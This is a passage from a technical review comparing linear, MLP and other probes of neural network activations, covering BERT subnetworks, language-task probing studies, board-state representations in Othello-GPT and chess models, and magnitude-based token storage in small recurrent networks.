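| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Part-of-speech tagging | Subnetwork | 93.4 | 87.5 | 71.5 |
| | MLP | 90.3 | 86.5 | 69.2 |
| Dependency parsing | Subnetwork | 86.9 | 54.3 | 39.8 |
| | MLP | 76.7 | 54.1 | 42.8 |
| Named entities | Subnetwork | 87.9 | 68.1 | 30.8 |
| | MLP | 84.8 | 69.4 | 53.3 |

The subnetwork probe was less accurate than the MLP on random models in only some of the tests, despite the claim of lower accuracy in the paper's abstract. It scored slightly higher than the MLP on tagging and parsing when the layers were reset, and still scored higher on tagging when everything was reset. The stronger evidence for the subnetwork probe is the gap between its scores on the trained model and on the one with reset layers, which is wider than the MLP's on all three tasks. On parsing, the gap is 32.6 points for the subnetwork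 probe and 22.6 for the MLP.

Masking can also give a network a new ability. Cao and colleagues cite earlier work in which masks alone adapted an image classifier to other tasks, and language models to tasks that normally require retraining the weights. The search may therefore assemble a parser that BERT never runs in normal use, when none of its weights are switched off. The reset tests reduce this concern but don't remove it. On the model with reset layers, the mask search scored 54.3 on parsing and retraining all the weights scored 79.1, so the search is a much weaker learning method than full training.

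The subnetworks' locations are further evidence that the search relies on what BERT learned. With a stronger penalty, the weights that stayed on in the trained model were concentrated in particular layers. These layers were lowest for part-of-speech tagging, higher for parsing and highest for named entities. In the model with reset layers, the weights that stayed on were spread evenly.

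## Linear and multilayer probes compared on language tasks

Several research groups have trained linear and MLP probes on the same language model activations. The MLP probe usually scores higher, by between a fraction of a point and 18 points. One explanation, which the evidence only partly supports, is that properties of single words are close to linear, while relations between words require the probe to multiply features, as in the XOR example.

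### Ten properties of a sentence

Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) made a broad early comparison of linear and MLP probes in *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector*. They studied encoders, which are networks that turn a whole sentence into a single vector, and trained probes to predict ten properties of the sentence from that vector. For each property, they used 100,000 training sentences and 10,000 test sentences. The linear probe was a logistic regression, and the MLP probe had 50, 100 or 200 hidden units, chosen on validation data.

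The table shows the accuracies for an encoder trained to translate English into French. The last column gives the share of the linear probe's errors that the MLP probe removed.

| Property | Linear | MLP | Gap in points | Errors removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentence length, in six ranges | 79.3 | 80.1 | 0.8 | 4% |
| Main phrases of the sentence, in order | 80.5 | 81.9 | 1.4 | 7% |
| Tense of the main verb | 87.8 | 89.5 | 1.7 | 14% |
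| Subject singular or plural | 88.1 | 90.3 | 2.2 | 18% |
| Two neighbouring words swapped or not | 71.2 | 73.7 | 2.5 | 9% |
| Object singular or plural | 86.3 | 89.1 | 2.8 | 20% |
| One noun or verb replaced or not | 69.9 | 73.2 | 3.3 | 11% |
| Two clauses swapped or not | 71.8 | 75.4 | 3.6 | 13% |
| Depth of the parse tree | 45.7 | 51.7 | 6.0 | 11% |

With 10,000 test sentences, an accuracy near 80 per cent has a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points, so the gap for sentence length could be noise. Most of the other gaps are too large to be noise.

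In the tenth task, the probe had to tell which of 1,000 words a sentence contained. Logistic regression consistently did better than the MLP, so Conneau and colleagues report only the accuracy of logistic regression, 58.3 per cent. The MLP may have done worse partly because it has to compute all 1,000 scores from a hidden layer of at most 200 units, a restriction that the linear probe does not have.

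Conneau and colleagues conclude that a linear probe can extract most of these properties. They add that the MLP beats it by more than three percentage points only on the tasks that arguably require the most nuanced knowledge of language: tree depth, replaced words and swapped clauses. The linear probe got more than half of the tree depths wrong, which left the MLP a lot of room to improve. If gains are instead measured as the share of the linear probe's errors that the MLP removes, the largest are on whether the subject and object are singular or plural.

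The results for an untrained encoder also complicate this reading. Conneau and colleagues ran the same architecture with random weights and fastText vectors as input. On the replaced-word task, the linear probe's accuracy fell from 73.0 per cent on the untrained encoder to 69.9 per cent on the trained one, while the MLP's barely changed, from 73.3 to 73.2 per cent. Training created the gap by making the information harder for a linear probe to read, without raising the MLP's accuracy.

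The results on the swapped-clause task fit the original interpretation better. Training the network raised the linear probe's accuracy from 69.1 to 71.8 per cent and the MLP's from 68.3 to 75.4. The network had apparently learned something relevant to the task, and the MLP could extract more of it than the linear probe could.

### Tasks on which linear probes did badly

Liu, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations*, used linear probes on seventeen tasks and then tried stronger probes on four tasks where the linear probes had performed poorly or that required very specific syntactic knowledge. They wanted to know whether the activations lacked the information or the linear probe was too weak to extract it.

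All four tasks label individual words. Besides recognizing names, the probe had to find words that need correcting, mark the words that belong to the parts joined by a conjunction such as "and", and name the phrase three levels above a word in the sentence's tree (its great-grandparent). The MLP had one hidden layer of 1,024 units. The largest model ran a recurrent network with 512 hidden units over the sentence in both directions before applying an MLP. The scores, out of 100, are for ELMo, at whichever layer suited each probe best:

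| Task | Linear | MLP | Recurrent network and MLP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Names | 82.85 | 87.19 | 90.05 |
| Grammatical errors | 29.37 | 47.45 | 48.34 |
| Joined parts | 38.72 | 55.09 | 87.07 |
| Great-grandparent phrase | 67.50 | 78.80 | 90.38 |

The MLP's hidden layer added 18 points on grammatical errors but only 4 on names. To separate the effect of capacity from that of context, Liu and colleagues also tried a small recurrent network with 200 hidden units, followed by a linear layer. This probe had slightly fewer parameters than the MLP, but it could combine a word's activation with those of earlier words, while the MLP received one word's activation at a time.

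On grammatical errors, the small recurrent network scored 48.90, close to the MLP. Liu and colleagues infer that the information was already in each word's activation but that the linear probe lacked the capacity to extract it. On great-grandparents, the recurrent network scored 84.96, six points more than the MLP, and they conclude that ELMo had not captured the necessary information.

The second conclusion is too strong. The MLP gained 11 points over the linear probe from the same single activation, so that activation contained some of the information in a form that the linear probe couldn't use. The recurrent network received the activations of several words, and its success suggests that together they contain information that one word's activation either lacks or holds in a form that the MLP couldn't extract.

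The large gap on grammatical errors may be specific to ELMo. A linear probe on the larger version of BERT scored 46.46, far more than the linear probe on ELMo and almost as much as the MLP on ELMo. Liu and colleagues did not train an MLP on BERT for this task, so the gap there could be smaller or just as large.

### Similar accuracy on real tags, different accuracy on random ones

As Hewitt and Liang's random tags showed, a hidden layer can also leave accuracy unchanged while greatly increasing what a probe can memorize. These are their results for the first layer of ELMo above the word embeddings:

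| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The wide MLP beats the linear probe by 0.1 points on real tags and by 21.6 points on random ones. Hewitt and Liang infer that a probe's accuracy reflects the probe as well as the activations. Alain and Bengio had compared probes to thermometers, but Hewitt and Liang compare them to "craftspeople", whose results depend on more than their materials.

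Hewitt and Liang found that MLP probes were more accurate than linear probes on dependency edge prediction, where the probe has to find which words depend on which. They could also redesign these MLPs to be more selective with a relatively small loss of accuracy. They do not conclude that linear probes are always better.

Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. Liu and colleagues' linear probe tagged 97.26 per cent of words correctly from ELMo's first layer above the embeddings and 96.45 per cent from the second, but Hewitt and Liang found that the second layer has higher selectivity.

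Pimentel and colleagues replied in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that a probe's ability to memorize does not invalidate an estimate made on held-out data. On this view, the probe's 92.8 per cent accuracy on random tags shows that ELMo's activations identify words, and is no reason to doubt its 97.3 per cent accuracy on real tags.

Hewitt and Liang's figures partly support this reply. The linear probe memorized much less than the MLP and was just as accurate on real tags, so the MLP's extra memory did not inflate its score. Barez and colleagues write in their survey that low selectivity means one cannot tell what the probe exploited. Low selectivity therefore doesn't show that the probe relied on memorized words.

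The reply does not show how much of the accuracy comes from grammar and how much from recognizing words. A baseline without context gives a rough estimate. Liu and colleagues' linear probe reached 90.49 per cent on GloVe vectors, which are the same for a word in every sentence. Most of the 97 per cent on ELMo therefore requires no knowledge of the sentence, whichever probe one uses. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) uses a control task to address the same problem.

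Another safeguard is to test the probe on words it has not seen. In Conneau and colleagues' tense and number tasks, no form of the target verb or noun appeared in both the training and the test sentences. The MLP still scored 1.7 to 2.8 points higher than the linear probe, so memorized target words cannot explain its advantage. Other words could still indicate the answer. In 95.2 per cent of the tense test sentences, the main verb's tense was also the most common tense in the sentence.

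### Spatial tasks in recent models

More recent studies apply the same comparison to large language models. In *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?*, Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026) gave models text about an observer who stands in a room and turns left or right several times, by 0, 90, 180, 270 or 360 degrees each time. The models had to work out what the observer would see after the last turn. At the end of each turn's description, linear probes predicted the turn's direction and angle, and the way the observer was now facing.

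The probes predicted direction and angle with over 99 per cent accuracy in most layers. They were much less accurate on the observer's orientation, which the text doesn't state. Accuracy on orientation was higher in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model trained on images as well as text, than in LLaMA2-7B. It rose over the first 20 layers of the Qwen model and fell over the last eight.

In preliminary tests, MLP probes predicted orientation more accurately than linear probes in both models, but Yang and colleagues drew the same conclusions from them. Accuracy was still higher for the Qwen model, and it rose and fell over the same layers. Yang and colleagues therefore used linear probes in the main experiments. They do not report the size or accuracy of the MLPs.

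These conclusions concern which model and which layers do better, and they hold as long as the MLP preserves the order. A claim about whether a model has worked out the orientation at all would be more sensitive to the choice of probe. For quarter and three-quarter turns, the orientation after the first turn is an XOR of direction and angle:

| First turn | 90 degrees | 270 degrees |
| --- | --- | --- |
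| Right | facing right | facing left |
| Left | facing left | facing right |

If a layer stored only direction and angle, each as a separate linear feature, an MLP probe could compute the orientation from them but a linear probe could not. A linear probe's success is therefore better evidence that the model has combined the two.

The MLP's accuracy also falls after layer 20, which makes it less likely that the model had only moved the orientation into a nonlinear form that linear probes would miss. The fall fits Yang and colleagues' explanation that the later layers shift from tracking orientation to selecting an answer.

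Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, state that a significant gap between linear and nonlinear probes would indicate a nonlinear representation. They gave Llama-3.2-3B sentences such as "The cup is above the table" and trained a linear probe and a nonlinear one, a shallow MLP, to predict which of six spatial relations each sentence described.

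| Layer | Linear probe | MLP probe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 24 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

Tehenan and colleagues conclude that the model encodes spatial relations linearly. Their result shows that a linear probe can read the relation at the last noun, after the model has carried it there from earlier in the sentence. But every sentence states its relation explicitly, so the probe only has to recognize which of six words or phrases occurred. Training and test sentences used different objects, so the probe could not rely on memorized pairs of objects, but the six relations were the same.

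An MLP also can't beat a perfect linear score, so this comparison couldn't reveal any second, nonlinear encoding of the relation in the activations. At layer 24 the MLP did worse than the linear probe, although a wide enough MLP can represent any linear probe. The size of a gap therefore depends on both the activations and how well each probe trained.

The rule can also fail when there is a gap, because the MLP probe itself may have multiplied features that are stored linearly, as in the XOR example.

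### Do relations require products?

Some evidence supports the idea that single-word properties are linear and relations between words need products. Adding a hidden layer to the probe barely improved part-of-speech tagging on ELMo, and Lee and Kondor's quadratic probe was no better than a linear one at telling singular words from plural ones in Pythia. But their quadratic probe did much better than the linear one at detecting whether a subject and verb agreed, and Hewitt and Liang's MLPs did better than linear probes at predicting dependency edges.

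Grammatical errors are a clear case against a simple division between words and relations. The label belongs to one word, yet the MLP's advantage on ELMo was 18 points. Arguably, the label still describes a relation, because whether a word is an error depends on how it fits the words around it. The results for the phrases above a word in the syntax tree suggest something similar. A linear probe on ELMo labelled the phrase directly above a word with 95.56 per cent accuracy, the next one up with 81.61 and the third with 67.50. All three tasks label a single word, but the higher phrases depend on more of the sentence.

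That reply can't explain every exception. Immer and colleagues found that the best probe for single-word tasks usually had a hidden layer. Sentence length involves no relation between words, yet it produced one of the largest gaps between linear and MLP probes in Conneau and colleagues' experiments. When they represented a sentence by the average of its fastText vectors, the linear probe reached 54.8 per cent on length and the MLP 66.6. A linear classifier given only the length got every sentence right, so the difficulty must lie in how the average encodes length.

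A likely reason is that averaging more words tends to bring the result closer to the overall mean, whatever the words are. Length would then show up as distance from the mean. The square of that distance is a sum of squared coordinates, which a linear probe can't compute. Here the probe needs products of features even though the label doesn't compare two words.

Relations can also be linearly accessible, as the spatial relations in Llama are, although the text names those. In the translation encoder, the MLP gained only 1.4 points on the order of a sentence's main phrases, which is a structural property. A network that processes words together can compare them itself and store the result along a direction, like the network in the XOR example that stores ab. Pythia could not do this in Lee and Kondor's agreement test because the test paired words from different sentences.

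Liu and colleagues came close to testing the explanation directly in their experiments on pairs of words. They gave the linear probe both words' activations and the coordinate-by-coordinate product of the two. The probe identified the type of grammatical link between the words with 96.13 per cent accuracy on ELMo and 77.54 per cent on GloVe. It is linear in its inputs, but the products make it a restricted quadratic probe of the activations. Liu and colleagues did not report results without the products, so we can't tell from this experiment how much the products contributed.

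The products were not enough for every relation. When the probe had to decide whether two expressions referred to the same thing, it reached only 71.33 per cent on the same layer of ELMo, slightly less than the 72.96 per cent on GloVe. On the larger version of BERT, the same kind of probe reached 81.14 per cent at layer 21.

The type of property therefore matters less than whether the network has already combined the relevant features by the layer being probed. For example, a linear probe for grammatical errors scored 13.44 on the lowest layer of the larger BERT, 46.46 on layer 19 and 41.29 on layer 24.

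## Board states in Othello and chess models

Board games allow a stricter test of probes than language does, because the rules determine what is on every square after every move. The best-known case is Othello-GPT, a network trained on lists of Othello moves. In 2022, an MLP probe recovered the board from the network's activations almost perfectly, while linear probes got at least a fifth of the tiles wrong. In 2023, a linear probe on the same network outperformed the MLP probe because the researchers had changed the labels.

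### Black, white or empty

Othello is a two-player game that starts with two black and two white discs in the centre of a 64-tile board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so finding the current colours from a list of moves means working out every flip.

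In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT, a transformer with 8 layers and 512 coordinates per activation, to predict the next move in a game of Othello. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each tile that a player can fill. It learned from 20 million randomly generated games, given as lists of moves without the rules or any picture of the board. After training, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before training. Memorized games can't explain this, because another copy trained without any games that began on tile C5, one of the four possible openings, still had an error rate of only 0.02 per cent.

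They then trained probes to predict whether each tile was black, white or empty. The table gives the lowest error rate at any layer, in per cent. It includes results for a network trained on a much smaller set of championship games between people.

| Network | Linear probe | MLP probe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | 26.7 | 25.4 |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6 | 9.4 |
| Trained on random games | 20.4 | 1.7 |

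Training the network on random games cut the linear probe's error rate by about 6 percentage points and the MLP probe's by almost 24. When Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100 random seeds, the error rates varied by no more than about 0.1 points, so chance variation can't account for the difference. They concluded that the network's representation of the board appeared to be "nonlinear in an essential way".

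*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the usual doubt about nonlinear probes, that the probe, rather than the model, may have computed the board. Results from the untrained network partly answer this doubt. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that a transformer with random weights almost certainly preserves its input, so its activations should still determine the list of moves. Yet the same kind of MLP probe got a quarter of the tiles wrong on that network. The probe evidently could not learn to compute the flips itself, so the trained network must have done most of that computation. The probe may still have added a simple last step, such as multiplying two features.

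### Editing the board through the MLP probe

Li and colleagues also tested whether the network uses what the probe found. They chose a tile, decided what its state should be instead, and adjusted the activation h by gradient descent until the probe reported the new board:

h ← h − α ∂loss/∂h

Here the loss measures how far the probe's output is from the desired board, and α is the step size. The probe's weights stay fixed. One edit was not enough, because later layers also use information that the edit did not change. In one example, the layer after the first edit changed the disc back. The researchers therefore repeated the edit at every layer from a chosen starting layer to the last.

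If N moves are legal on the edited board, the network's N most probable moves should be those moves. Li and colleagues counted an error for each illegal move in the network's top N and each legal move missing from it. Over 1,000 test positions, the network averaged 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. In another 1,000 tests, on boards that no legal game can reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network's training games contained no such boards, so the edit could not have worked just by switching the network to a memorized position.

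### Mine, yours or empty

Nanda reported in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* that a linear probe could recover the board after all. He estimated that the result took about 20 hours of work. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) give the full account in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. Wattenberg had also worked on the original study.

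New linear probes on the same trained Othello network classified discs by ownership instead of colour. A disc counted as "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and as "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. The best linear probe's accuracy rose from 75.0 per cent on colours to 99.6 per cent on ownership. The best MLP probe on colours had reached 98.7 per cent.

The XOR example explains the jump. For a disc on a given tile, let a be +1 if the disc is mine and −1 if it is yours. Let b be +1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is.

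| | Black to move (b = +1) | White to move (b = −1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mine (a = +1) | black | white |
| Yours (a = −1) | white | black |

Let a be +1 if a disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let b be +1 if black is to move and −1 if white is. The disc is black when a and b agree, so its colour is the product ab, where +1 means black. If a layer stores ownership and turn along separate directions, an MLP probe can recover the colour but a linear probe can't. In that case the network did the hard part, since it computed which discs had been flipped, and the MLP probe probably did the multiplication.

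Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) point out in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* that ownership is also more convenient for predicting moves. A move is legal if a straight line from the empty tile runs through one or more of "yours" and ends in "mine". That rule is the same for both players, whereas a network that stored colours would need one version for black and another for white. The disadvantage is that after each move, every disc already on the board switches between "mine" and "yours" unless it was flipped. This adds little work for a transformer, because it computes a new activation at each position in the move list anyway. Nanda and colleagues found attention heads that draw only on every other move, either those of the player about to move or those of the opponent.

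### What the linear probe on colours had found

Simple arithmetic suggests that the linear probe on colours did little more than detect empty tiles. A game starts with 4 discs and each move adds one, so over a whole game about 53 per cent of tiles are occupied and 47 per cent are empty. A probe that recognizes every empty tile and tosses a coin for the colour of every disc would have an accuracy of

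0.47 + 0.53 / 2 = 0.735

or 73.5 per cent, close to the 75.0 per cent that Nanda and colleagues measured. (A line can also get 75 per cent of the four XOR corners right, but that match is a coincidence, since the accuracy here includes empty tiles.)

The assumption about empty tiles is realistic. A tile becomes occupied when its token appears in the list and never becomes empty again, so the network only has to collect the moves played so far. Nanda and colleagues found that a linear probe distinguished empty from occupied tiles with 98.9 per cent accuracy after the first layer's attention step.

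The linear probe in the original study did somewhat better, at 79.6 per cent. By the same arithmetic, it would have got the colour of roughly 60 per cent of the discs right. A linear probe can do better than chance without multiplying anything, because whose turn it is gives a weak clue to a disc's colour. The player who has just moved has added a disc and flipped others, so that player's colour tends to be more common.

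The two papers' results for untrained networks differ too much to compare. Li and colleagues report error rates for linear probes that correspond to 71 to 73 per cent accuracy, while Nanda and colleagues report 34 to 37 per cent accuracy. The lower range is worse than always guessing "empty", so the two baselines can't be measuring the same thing.

### Editing the board with one vector

Because the new probe was linear, Nanda and colleagues could replace gradient descent with addition. To turn "yours" into "mine" on a tile, they added a multiple of the probe's "mine" vector for that tile to the activation at each layer. They could also erase a disc by adding the "empty" vector. These are the average numbers of errors over 1,000 test cases:

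| Edit | No edit | Gradient descent on the MLP probe | Adding a vector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Changing a disc's colour | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Erasing a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

Both methods probably make much the same change to the activations. The turn is fixed within a position, so when black is about to move, turning a white disc black means turning "yours" into "mine". Gradient descent could have produced the desired MLP probe output by changing the stored turn instead. But later layers seem to use ownership, so changing only the turn would not have made the network's moves fit the edited board. The original edits worked, which suggests that they mainly changed ownership, although the probe that guided them had learned colours.

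Nanda and colleagues found another linear feature that the network was not explicitly trained to compute: which discs the latest move had flipped. Subtracting the feature's direction for one flipped disc reduced the average number of errors from 1.69 to 0.49, measured against a board on which that disc had not flipped. This edit was less precise than changing ownership directly, but it shows that the feature affects the predicted moves.

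### Where the network uses the board

Hazineh and colleagues trained their own 8-layer network and got nearly the same accuracies, at most 75.8 per cent on colours and 99.5 per cent on ownership. They also trained smaller networks, and even one with a single layer and a single attention head predicted legal moves about 95 per cent of the time. A linear probe recovered ownership from a one-layer network about as well as from the first layer of the 8-layer network, where its accuracy was 90.8 per cent.

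In the one-layer networks, editing the board along the probe's directions did not change the predicted moves as expected. A linear probe could read the board from these networks, but they did not appear to use it. The same edits did work in a network with four layers and one head, much as they did in the 8-layer network.

Within the large network, too, linear accessibility did not guarantee use. Edits worked best in the middle layers and had almost no effect in the last two, although probe accuracy was near its peak there. Hazineh and colleagues suggest that the network uses the board state in the middle layers and not afterwards. High probe accuracy is therefore not enough to show that a layer is the right one to study. *From States to Dynamics* (2026), which looks for signs of rule violations in the same kind of network, chose the activations after layer 5 for their high probe accuracy,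 which at least avoids the last two layers.

The board state also explains less of the network's behaviour late in the game. From about move 30, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete, correct board. Most of the remaining empty tiles may be legal moves by then, so the network could find legal moves by a simpler method. Edits after move 30 still reduced the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the network continues to use the board to some extent. Hazineh and colleagues found their edits less effective late in the game, but they edited one layer at a time, while Nanda and colleagues edited several.

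More detailed evidence comes from individual neurons. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) tried to predict the output of each neuron in the network's own MLPs with a small decision tree. Each tree uses a few yes-or-no questions about which tiles are mine, yours or empty, which move came last and which discs it flipped. In layer 5, counting from zero, the trees explained more than 70 per cent of the variance for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. A typical rule is "this tile is empty, the next one on the diagonal is yours, and the one after that is mine", which makes the empty tile a legal move.

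To test the rules, Singh and colleagues set the neurons for one such pattern to zero. For tiles outside the central 16, the probability of the matching move fell below 1 per cent of its original value in 7.7 per cent of cases. When the same move was legal because of a different pattern, this happened in only 0.8 per cent of cases. The neurons thus contribute to the moves their rules describe, but other parts of the network usually keep the move's probability from falling that far. The trees received only ownership labels, so the experiment doesn't compare ownership with colour, but it does show that later layers compute something that is simple to state in terms of "mine" and "yours".

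### Chess

The Othello results might have depended on artificial data. Karvonen (2024) reports in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* that the linear methods had worked poorly on the network trained on human Othello games. Karvonen suspected that there were too few human Othello games and turned to chess, where 16 million human games were available.

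He trained one network with 8 layers and another with 16 to predict the next character in written game records such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". Both made legal moves more than 99 per cent of the time. Linear probes then predicted which of 13 states each square was in: empty, or one of six kinds of piece in either colour. The best accuracies were:

| Network | Trained | Untrained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 layers | 99.1 | 75.0 |
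| 16 layers | 99.6 | 74.7 |

The scores for untrained networks look high because at least half the squares on a chessboard are always empty.

Karvonen accounted for ownership by training one set of probes on positions after white's moves and another on positions after black's. Within each set, it is always the same player's turn, so colour and ownership differ by at most a change of sign. This removes the XOR problem, so a linear probe can learn either label.

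*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) instead gives chess pieces the same colour label regardless of whose turn it is, as in the original Othello study. If a chess network stores whether each piece belongs to the player to move, a single linear probe trained on colour labels could do badly even if the network tracks the board perfectly. In some of the paper's experiments, the probe and the network train together, which may push the network to store colours in a form the probe can read. A good score in those experiments is therefore weak evidence of what a network learns from moves alone.

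To test whether his networks used their internal representation of the board, Karvonen found a piece that the network was about to move and subtracted the probe's vector for that piece on that square. If the edit worked, the network's next moves would be legal on a board without the piece. For the 16-layer network, the share of legal moves on the altered board rose from 40.5 to 92.0 per cent. However, deleting one pawn also reduced the probes' confidence about the others.

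Human games, unlike random ones, also vary in the players' skill. A linear probe on the 16-layer network could distinguish games by weak players (rated below 1550) from games by strong ones (above 2050) with 90.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 69.3 per cent on an untrained network. When Karvonen added a skill vector to the network's activations, the network's win rate against a chess program rose from 16.7 to 43.2 per cent in games starting from positions reached by 20 random moves. He suggests that the random opening had led the network to predict the moves of weak players.

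### Right about the information, wrong about its form

Converting colour labels to ownership labels requires only one bit per position, whose turn it is. That bit is the same for all 64 tiles and doesn't identify which discs have flipped. Such a small change weakens the objection that a researcher who is free to relabel the data can eventually make almost any property look linear.

To test how much of a probe's accuracy requires information about flips, Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained classifiers on a summary of the moves instead of the network's activations. For each tile, the summary recorded whether anyone had played there, which player it was and how long ago, but ignored flips. These classifiers got 80 per cent of colours right, compared with 74.5 per cent for a linear probe on Othello-GPT's activations. The linear probe's result on colours is therefore no evidence that the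 network computes flips. On ownership, classifiers trained on the same kind of summary got 81 per cent right, while the linear probe got 98.6 per cent.

Garg also trained nonlinear probes on both kinds of label, which the earlier papers had not done. (For each tile, he used an MLP or a linear probe, whichever did better on validation data.) The best accuracies from the four studies are:

| Study | Colour, linear | Colour, nonlinear | Ownership, linear | Ownership, nonlinear |
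| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Li and colleagues | 79.6 | 98.3 | | |
| Nanda and colleagues | 75.0 | 98.7 | 99.6 | |
| Hazineh and colleagues | 75.8 | | 99.5 | |
| Garg | 74.5 | 89.2 | 98.6 | 98.5 |

Garg's nonlinear probe on colours did worse than the earlier ones, probably because it had fewer training examples, about 4,700 positions per tile. His comparison is still useful because he changed only the labels. The nonlinear probe beat the linear one by almost 15 points on colours but did no better on ownership. The gap therefore came from the choice of label, and a researcher who had tried only colours could not have seen this from the accuracies.

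The MLP probe results correctly indicated that the network had worked out the board. The probe's accuracy was far above what the untrained network or a summary without flips allows, and edits based on the probe changed the predicted moves as they should. The results were also correct in indicating that colour is not linearly accessible, so Nanda and colleagues write that their results don't contradict the earlier ones. The mistake was to conclude that the board as a whole was encoded nonlinearly because colour was.

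The linear probe describes that form better, but incompletely. It classifies each of the 64 squares separately into one of three states, which makes 192 directions. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) points out that this ignores how squares and colours are separate concepts that combine on every tile.

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) object more broadly that probes can exploit spurious correlations and don't show how a network arranges its information overall. They trained seven language models on Othello, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and looked for a linear map from one model's activations to another's. The aligned activations were very similar, which they regard as stronger evidence for an internal board than the probing results. But all the models learned from the same kinds of move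 lists, so the similarity could come partly from the moves themselves. Unlike the edits, the similarity does not show that the models track flipped discs or use them to choose a move.

Even when a probe finds the right information and an edit to the encoding works, it can be unclear whether to call the encoding linear. Nanda and colleagues imagine a network that calculates the gravitational force between two objects, with a neuron that outputs the square of the distance between them. A linear probe could read the squared distance from that neuron exactly, but the distance only imperfectly. Newton's law uses the squared distance, so the network may have stored the quantity in the most natural form for its task, as Othello-GPT did with "mine" and "yours".

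## Features stored in nonlinear form

A gap between linear and nonlinear probes can come from badly chosen labels. In Othello, changing the labels was enough to make an apparently nonlinear encoding linear. The best evidence that this doesn't always work comes from small recurrent networks that store several tokens along the same directions and distinguish them only by magnitude.

### Tokens stored at different scales

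In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Manning and colleagues trained gated recurrent unit (GRU) networks to read up to nine random tokens and then repeat them in order. There were 30 possible tokens, and the network had to hold the whole sequence in one activation. Even the smallest network, with 48 coordinates, repeated 95 per cent of sequences without a mistake.

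A GRU updates its activation after each token by

hₜ = (1 − zₜ)hₜ₋₁ + zₜuₜ

where uₜ is the new content and zₜ, called a gate, sets how much of it to let in. Each coordinate has its own gate, with a value between 0 and 1. In the network with 1,024 coordinates, the gates close abruptly and at different times. A closed gate freezes its coordinate, so each position in the sequence gets coordinates of its own, which a linear probe can read. In the network with 64 coordinates, all the gates close gradually and together. Every token goes into the same coordinates, but each at a smaller scale than the one before.

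When this network starts to repeat the sequence, the first token makes the largest contribution to the activation, so the output layer picks it. The network then receives that token as its next input and subtracts its contribution, which leaves the second token as the largest. Csordás and colleagues call this an "onion" representation, because the network peels off one layer at a time. They also built a toy version in which each scale is 0.4 times the last:

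h = x₁ + 0.4x₂ + 0.16x₃ + …

Here x₁ is the vector for the first token, x₂ for the second, and so on. The later scales add up to less than 0.67, so the first token always has the largest total weight, even if all the later positions contain the same token.

An even smaller example shows why a linear probe fails. Suppose there are only two tokens, A = +1 and B = −1, and the activation is a single number:

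| Sequence | h = t₁ + 0.4t₂ | First token | Second token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B, B | −1.4 | B | B |
| B, A | −0.6 | B | A |
| A, B | +0.6 | A | B |
| A, A | +1.4 | A | A |

A threshold at zero separates the two values of the first token. The second token alternates down the column, so no single threshold can separate its values. With nine tokens, h would have 512 values, and the ninth token would alternate from each value to the next. Each ReLU unit can add only one bend to an MLP's output, so an MLP with one hidden layer would need about 510 units to match the ninth token. Subtracting the known tokens one by one instead takes eight repetitions of the same step.

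New labels don't help much here. A threshold recovers the second token once the first is known, but recovering the ninth requires knowing all eight before it, whereas relabelling the Othello board required only one extra bit. The network also has to output these tokens, so it would be hard to argue that they are the wrong labels.

### Reading and editing the layers

Csordás and colleagues tried to decode the full sequence with a linear probe, an MLP probe, and a peeling probe. The peeling probe uses a small MLP to identify the dominant token, subtracts a learned vector for that token, scaled for its position, and repeats.

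They also tried two ways of replacing a token in the stored sequence. The linear edit looks for a separate subspace for each position and swaps in its contents from another sequence. The scaled edit adds the difference between the new and old tokens' vectors, multiplied by a learned scale for the position:

h′ = h + sⱼ(e_new − e_old)

The table gives the success rates in per cent:

| Coordinates | Linear probe | MLP probe | Peeling probe | Linear edit | Scaled edit |
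| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 48 | 1 | 2 | 92 | 0 | 83 |
| 64 | 1 | 4 | 97 | 0 | 87 |
| 128 | 31 | 55 | 100 | 1 | 89 |
| 256 | 89 | 98 | 100 | 18 | 91 |
| 512 | 97 | 100 | 100 | 91 | 95 |
| 1,024 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 94 |

These must be rates for whole sequences, since a random guess at one token would be right 3 per cent of the time. The linear probe could therefore score 1 per cent and still recover some tokens. It could presumably read the first one, as the network's own linear output layer does.

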